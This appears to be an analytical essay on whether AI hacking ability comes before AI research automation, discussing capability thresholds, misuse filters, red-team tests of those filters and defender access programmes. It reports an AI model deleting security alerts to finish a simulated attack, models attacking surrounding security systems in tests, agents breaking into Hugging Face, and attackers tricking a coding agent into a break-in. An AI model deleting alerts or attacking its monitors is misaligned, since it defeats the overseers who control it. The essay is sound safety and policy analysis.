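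Cheaper models improved too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) gives results from a test of staged attacks with filters off. Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges, the mid-priced Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and the budget model Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. The test seems to be CyScenarioBench, on which the previous mid-priced model, Sonnet 5, scored 3.3% and Mythos 5 scored 47.0%. If so, by September Anthropic was selling a mid-priced model that planned attacks about as well as its best model had in June.

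The gap between Haiku and Opus also suggests that general ability accounts for much of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The three 5.5 models came out within about three weeks of one another, but Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, is far behind the others at staged attacks and managed to run its own code in only four of 410 trials on V8 flaws.

### Adding hacking skill or holding back research skill

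A model could also become better at hacking without becoming better at research. Cyber-Zero (Zhuo et al., 2025) shows how to train a model for hacking skill alone. The researchers had language models turn public write-ups of solved capture-the-flag tasks into simulated records of an agent at work, then trained open models on those records. Scores on three sets of capture-the-flag tasks rose by up to 13.1 percentage points.

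This is evidence against the view that hacking skill is purely a by-product, at least for weaker models, because they clearly had something to learn about security that their general training hadn't taught them. It doesn't show that only hacking improved, since the tests covered nothing else. Training on records of an agent persisting at a long task might also make a model better at other long tasks.

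OpenAI and Google both offer "cyber" versions of their models. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* links to a report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and describes the model as able to find and exploit security flaws. That description could fit either a model trained on more security work, which would add skill, or the ordinary model made to refuse less, which would leave its skill unchanged. Telling these apart would require testing the ordinary and cyber versions with refusals and filters switched off in both. If they scored the same, the cyber version would not be evidence about whether the skills can be separated.

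Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 clearly differ in permission rather than skill, since they have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5 does worse on hacking tests only because filters intercept the requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find vulnerabilities, so that model is more likely to have gained skill.

In November 2026, Anthropic tried to limit research ability separately. While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising code for AI chips and improving the design of language models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model is about as good at these skills as Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic says related abilities such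 as agentic coding were unaffected.

Anthropic held back its model's ability to optimise chip code without holding back its general coding skill. This suggests that optimising chip code takes more than coding skill, and that even closely related programming skills can be partly separated. Mowshowitz (2026) provides some outside support in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reporting that METR tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. He also disputes Anthropic's wider judgement about how close its models are to automating research.

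The same model's hacking results are mixed. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities it could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its filters off. A newer model may have read about more of these flaws in training, but searches for unknown bugs also suggest improvement. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches of Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

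On Anthropic's other hacking tests, though, Mythos 5.2 was about level with Opus 5.5, according to a footnote cited in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The new models beat Opus 5.5 on nearly every test the company ran, so it is odd that most hacking scores stayed flat, as did the research skills Anthropic had held back. Perhaps exploit development uses some of the same low-level programming skills as optimising chip code, so limiting the second also limited the first. Scores on the hacking tests may also have been near the maximum already. The improvement in finding flaws still shows that a developer can limit some research engineering skills without stopping progress in vulnerability discovery.

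### Filters that block requests

A developer that can't or won't keep hacking skill out of a model can try to stop people from using that skill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as a single model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's filter for Opus 5 has two stages. A small program called a probe checks the model's internal activity during every conversation for signs of hacking. If it finds any, a separate language model reads the exchange and helps determine whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 takes it over. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of forbidden exchanges, especially long agent tasks, and on attacks that automated testers had used to get past earlier versions.

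Filters are necessary because models don't reliably refuse malicious requests. In August 2026, attackers persuaded the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it to attack seven companies, Mediasat reports. Without its extra filters, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Anthropic's Claude Code tests.

The filters seem fairly strong. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours attacking the filters on Opus 5 and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work readily on other tasks. Two more firms completed none. Anthropic says it doesn't expect the filters to be perfect.

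A filter doesn't make a model less able to hack, so it offers no protection if someone steals the weights. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. A company that hopes to build an AI researcher first and worry about hackers later would therefore still have to guard a model with both abilities.

Anthropic has used the same method on AI research. Fable 5 came with a filter for work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic was concerned that the model might speed up rival developers with weaker safeguards. The company says the filter is narrow and shouldn't affect most AI research.

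### Why source code is allowed and compiled programs are not

Fable 5's filters blocked searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic changed this for Opus 5, which lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Opus 5 still blocks searches of compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions and are much harder for people to read.

The reasoning is that a company has the source code of its own software and wants to fix it, while an attacker who targets a commercial product often has only the compiled version. Finding bugs is also such a normal part of programming that a coding model that refused to do it would be much less useful. The overlap between programming and security limits what a filter can do here, because a request like "check this code for mistakes" is both a programming task and a security task.

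The rule is only a rough guide to intentions, because anyone can read open-source code, including attackers, and much of the world's important software is open source. Mowshowitz notes that the rule favours those who share only their compiled programs. The filter also stops some defenders who have good reasons to examine compiled software, for instance when they depend on a product whose maker won't show them the code.

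For open-source software, the rule allows vulnerability discovery and relies on the separate block on exploit development. This makes sense if exploit development is the scarcer ability. The results for Opus 5 suggest that it was scarcer in July, though less so by September.

### What the filters flagged on a general benchmark

FrontierBench tests science and engineering, not hacking. Its 74 difficult command-line tasks include physics simulation, computational biology, formal proofs and making graphics processors run faster. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on it, the filters flagged 42% of the model's calls, and the flagged calls came from 26% of the attempts. For Opus 5, they flagged 5% of calls, from 4% of attempts.

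Most of the 42% was probably due to caution in the filters' design, so it doesn't show that nearly half of serious technical work looks like hacking. Fable 5 also has filters for biology, chemistry, copying of the model and frontier AI development, and FrontierBench has tasks that could set off several of these. And the share fell to 5% in the next model, while Anthropic's hacking filter still caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's. That could not have happened if ordinary engineering and hacking were impossible to tell apart.

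False alarms still make a model less useful. When a filter flagged Fable 5's work, Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7% on the benchmark, took over. Fable 5 scored 33.7% with these interruptions and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, so this test can't show which of the two is better at engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.5%, never triggered a filter. A company that filters heavily may lose customers, even those with no interest in hacking, to one that filters less.

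### Defenders and verified access

Security professionals lose the most from these filters, because testing a defence often means attacking it. A penetration tester may send the same request as a criminal, and a filter can't detect that the tester has the owner's permission.

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how badly this can turn out. Mowshowitz understands from reports that the company's defenders tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He blames Hugging Face for not having applied for the exemption that Anthropic offers to security professionals. But a company is poorly placed to apply during a break-in, and smaller organisations may not know that the exemption exists.

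Anthropic has responded to such complaints with its Cyber Verification Program. Approved defenders can use Opus 5 for vulnerability research and bug bounty work, and businesses can apply for permission to do penetration testing. Because the program checks who users are, it also addresses a problem seen in earlier intrusions, where criminals told the model they had authorisation.

The limits have nevertheless spread to more models. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model with these cyber safeguards. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the wider safety margin temporary and said it was working to reduce false alarms. A defender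 without verification could therefore get worse help with some tasks than Opus 5.5 could give.

By November, Anthropic had loosened the system somewhat. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. Business customers outside the verification programme can also use the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, but only through Claude Security, a service that scans their own code for flaws.

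## Which ability takes effect first

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their best models mainly because of hacking, so hacking ability seems to have arrived before research ability. But the order may depend on what counts as arriving: someone getting practical use out of the ability, a developer deciding that a model has reached a formal danger level, or effects showing up in measurements of the wider world.

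| Meaning of arrival | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| First practical use | Autumn 2024: Big Sleep finds an unknown flaw in SQLite. 2025: a criminal uses Claude Code against at least 17 organisations | From February 2025: Anthropic has Claude Code, and Claude's share of the company's code starts to grow. By February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex helps debug its own training |
| Formal danger level | February 2026: High at OpenAI, as a precaution. September 2026: Critical at OpenAI | Not reached by Opus 5 at Anthropic (July 2026) or by Astra at OpenAI (September 2026) |
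| Measured effect in the world | April 2026: serious recorded vulnerabilities at 21 organisations are 142% above the 2025 baseline | March 2026: Anthropic's researchers estimate that AI has roughly quadrupled their output |

Hacking is clearly ahead of research automation on formal capability levels. Their measured effects are harder to compare, because victims, security companies and public databases all record hacking, while research automation happens inside a few companies that decide what to publish about it.

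### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades both abilities on the same scale. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
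|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It automates either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Critical | With no human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. Or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal | The model fully automates AI research. The sign is either a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

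In December 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High on both scales but expected its models to reach High in cybersecurity soon. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for hacking because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had no definitive proof. It ruled out a High rating for self-improvement.

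Most of the model's improvement was on long attacks. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, while its capture-the-flag score stayed the same. On research engineering, it was about as good as GPT-5.2-Codex at reproducing changes to OpenAI's own code. It was slightly worse at diagnosing 20 research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

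OpenAI's model reached the High cyber level without any measured gain in research engineering. A plausible reason is that OpenAI trained it directly to find vulnerabilities.

GPT-6 Astra was rated one level higher. OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

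OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. OpenAI's experts had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to take over a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 more to take over the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

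External tests by Irregular were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own experiments and on what counts as "well-protected".

Astra remained below High for self-improvement. It fixed 78% of 41 real bugs that came from OpenAI's research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but fell short of the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI notes this doesn't show that Astra could design and carry out a frontier-scale training run.

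### Anthropic's and Google's levels

Anthropic says that Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, because the model isn't close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and hasn't caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. According to the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is a doubling of the pace, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold increase.

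*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the companies' cybersecurity definitions, which differ in wording and precision. Anthropic's definition covers models that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's first level covers models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Meta's definition is more concrete and covers models that can take over a fully patched corporate network on their own.

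The Forum points out that words such as "significant" leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Two companies could get the same test results for the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5 results reports whether the model crossed the AI research threshold, but for cybersecurity it only compares the model with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's ratings are therefore the clearest evidence of which formal level was reached first.

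### Whether OpenAI set the cyber levels lower

Astra reached OpenAI's top level for hacking without reaching the lower level for self-improvement. This could mean that its hacking ability is more advanced, or just that OpenAI's cyber levels are easier to reach.

The two High levels measure different things. A model can reach High in cybersecurity if tests show that it can carry out attacks. To reach High in self-improvement, it has to make a large enough difference to every researcher at OpenAI, and that also depends on how well the staff use it. An equivalent level for cybersecurity would require the model to make every hacker much more productive, and Astra might not have reached it by September.

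The Critical levels are even harder to compare. Elite security teams can already find and exploit unknown browser flaws, so the cyber level requires something people can do, though not as cheaply or as often. The self-improvement level requires a superhuman scientist or a fivefold speed-up. *OpenAI's red line* argues that this level comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI had to act. At five times the 2024 pace, that progress would take about seven months.

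The High levels are a fairer comparison, and hacking does seem to be ahead there. For research automation, High means an assistant worth a good mid-career engineer to each OpenAI researcher. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that this level was not too high and that models below it weren't scary in this respect. Astra did work on browsers and operating systems that few human specialists could do, yet OpenAI did not think it reached High for research automation. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that same month to have an automated research "intern".

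OpenAI also had little reason to avoid a High self-improvement rating just to save work. That rating requires only strong security controls, which GPT-5.3-Codex already needed because OpenAI treated it as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A High cyber rating requires more, including safeguards against misuse before release.

However, OpenAI has replaced two self-improvement tests. Models were getting close to full marks on one, which involved reproducing code changes. The other involved diagnosing research problems, and some of those problems turned out to be impossible to solve under the test conditions. Replacing the tests was reasonable, since a high score on them might never have been enough for a High rating, but it makes it harder to tell how close the models have come to that rating.

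Outsiders also have less evidence about self-improvement than about hacking. *OpenAI's red line* says that self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which GPT-5.5's system card reported no external testing. Astra's card likewise includes Irregular's results for hacking but only OpenAI's own results for self-improvement. If OpenAI underestimated Astra's ability to do AI research, nobody outside the company could easily have shown it.

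### The argument from retries

There is a simple argument for why an unreliable AI system might become dangerous as a hacker before it is useful as a researcher. A hacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 works is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Suppose a research project instead has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the system gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance that the whole project succeeds is:

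0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

With these numbers, a system that fails at most hacking attempts would still almost always get in eventually. Most research projects would fail even if a system usually succeeded at each step. But the calculation depends on several assumptions.

It assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate because it can always break into one target in ten and never into the other nine. Thirty attempts on the same target would then be no better than one. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 27% of attempts on average, but it never solved four of the ten challenges. Repeated attempts help most when a model fails through bad luck or carelessness, and much less when it lacks an ability the task requires.

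This matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which target they hit. In the same example, attacking 30 randomly chosen targets once each would still give a 96% chance of at least one success. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations are currently safe because expert attackers are scarce and have better targets. A company with 50 employees may have weak defences but never be attacked by an expert. Cheap AI attacks could remove this protection, even if the AI is no better than the experts.

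The calculation also leaves out the chance that a failed attack alerts the defenders. If each failure had a one in five chance of doing so, and the defenders then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting in would fall from 96% to about 36%, almost the same as for the research project.

In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex's early attempts set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found an unintended way to delete the alerts, but it could not complete the task after OpenAI blocked that method. OpenAI counts consistency among the skills that attackers needed in every severe incident it studied, partly because consistency helps them avoid discovery.

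Alarms protect an organisation only if someone responds to them, and Irregular warns that a flood of AI attacks could produce more alerts than analysts can check. Alarms also do not stop vulnerability discovery or exploit development when attackers work on their own copy of the software. The argument from retries is strongest for these two parts of hacking, because an attacker can fail thousands of times in private and use only the exploit that works.

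An intrusion, by contrast, depends on a series of steps all succeeding, as a research project does. A model that had one try at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, and a 90% chance of getting each right, would complete the range about 3% of the time. Mythos Preview did far better, partly because an agent can repeat a failed step on a range with no defenders.

Researchers can often repeat steps too. If the research agent could recognise each failure and retry that step once, its success rate per step would rise from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing all ten steps from 35% to about 90%. Retrying works when failure is obvious, as with a crashed program or a slow training script, but not when the agent accepts a bad result as a good one, as Fei and colleagues' agents often did.

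The argument therefore favours any task where success is easy to recognise and little is lost when an attempt fails, which includes much research engineering as well as exploit development. It does not favour an intrusion against alert defenders, or a frontier training run, which is too expensive to repeat 30 times.

### The case that research help came first

Research help arguably came first, because AI companies were using coding agents every day before they restricted any model's release over hacking. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's new code in May 2026, so it was probably already writing much of it in April, when the company withheld Mythos Preview from general sale.

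The Decoder reports that OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find bugs in the model's training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results. This happened before OpenAI released the model and announced its High cyber rating.

But companies use a model internally before they finish testing and releasing it, so early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex may have been just as good at hacking while they were helping the staff. Some of the help was also not research. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* gives examples such as investigating a caching problem and adjusting the number of processors to cope with surges in traffic, which keep a product running but don't help anyone learn how to build a better model.

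This case also compares the first use of one ability with the first restriction of the other. If we compare first uses, hacking came first, since Big Sleep found a vulnerability in SQLite a few months before Anthropic launched Claude Code. Anthropic also restricted hacking first, but only by about two months, since Fable 5 came with a filter for frontier AI development in June 2026.

The case that research automation takes effect first is more convincing if taking effect means routine use. Programmers at AI companies could give an agent small jobs all day and correct its mistakes, and nobody was trying to stop them. A hacker's agent might face defenders, refusals from the model and a ban from the company that provides it. Agents could therefore become useful for research engineering with less skill than they would need to break into a well-protected network. This advantage applies to supervised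 work. The evidence that agents can do valuable work without supervision is better for exploit development than for open-ended research.

### How defence changes the date of danger

Hacking ability becomes dangerous only if attackers can use it against something that is still vulnerable. The danger may begin later than the date a model passes a test if defenders get the same ability first and repair their software, or sooner if they find flaws faster than they can repair them.

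The time available to fix software vulnerabilities seems to be shrinking. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. IAPS thinks AI has probably contributed.

These averages may exaggerate the change. If they group flaws by the date of disclosure, the latest figure can't yet include flaws that attackers will take a year to exploit. The true average for flaws disclosed in 2026 would then be longer than 20 hours. But even a much longer average would be a problem for organisations that patch slowly.

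IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that use software to control physical equipment, such as power grids and factories. Only 15% installed patches at least monthly. If a system is patched once a quarter, the average patch is installed about 45 days after its release. Nearly half of the respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about having to shut equipment down.

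For such organisations, a defender's discovery of a flaw can increase the danger for a while. When the software's maker publishes a patch, attackers can use it to work out a flaw that may previously have been secret, then exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The ExploitBench results suggest that AI models are well suited to this kind of attack.

IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, which would give China a model as good as Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. Even if that estimate was right, the head start from Project Glasswing did not help all defenders equally. Glasswing's known participants were mostly large technology companies and did not seem to include the main makers of industrial equipment. Some industrial systems are also so old that their makers no longer repair them.

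Seven months may be enough to fix a browser, which can update itself on most computers within days, but not to replace a water treatment plant's control system. The date at which hacking ability becomes dangerous therefore depends on the victim, and the same model could threaten those who have not had time to replace their systems when others are already protected.

Staged access can also change when an ability takes effect. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests to demonstrate an exploit under that programme's settings, compared with 2.4% under the ordinary settings. Defenders can use these demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. They keep this advantage until attackers obtain a similar model without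 the safeguards.

Irregular thinks defenders could win this race in the long run if they use AI to make lasting improvements, such as limiting what an intruder can reach from one compromised machine. Each improvement makes every later attack less rewarding. Irregular works on AI security, so it may be inclined to favour investment in it. Its reasoning is sound for flaws that stay fixed, but weaker where developers keep adding new code with new flaws.

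A head start for outside defenders doesn't help much if the danger begins inside an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, and OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by its own models as a separate risk from misuse. It later built tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult hacking task. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that passing tests like these doesn't prove a model will be reliable elsewhere.

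OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the break-in, and didn't restart the large training run it had postponed until 28 August. So if hacking ability arrives first, the precautions it requires can delay the models that would automate more of AI research.
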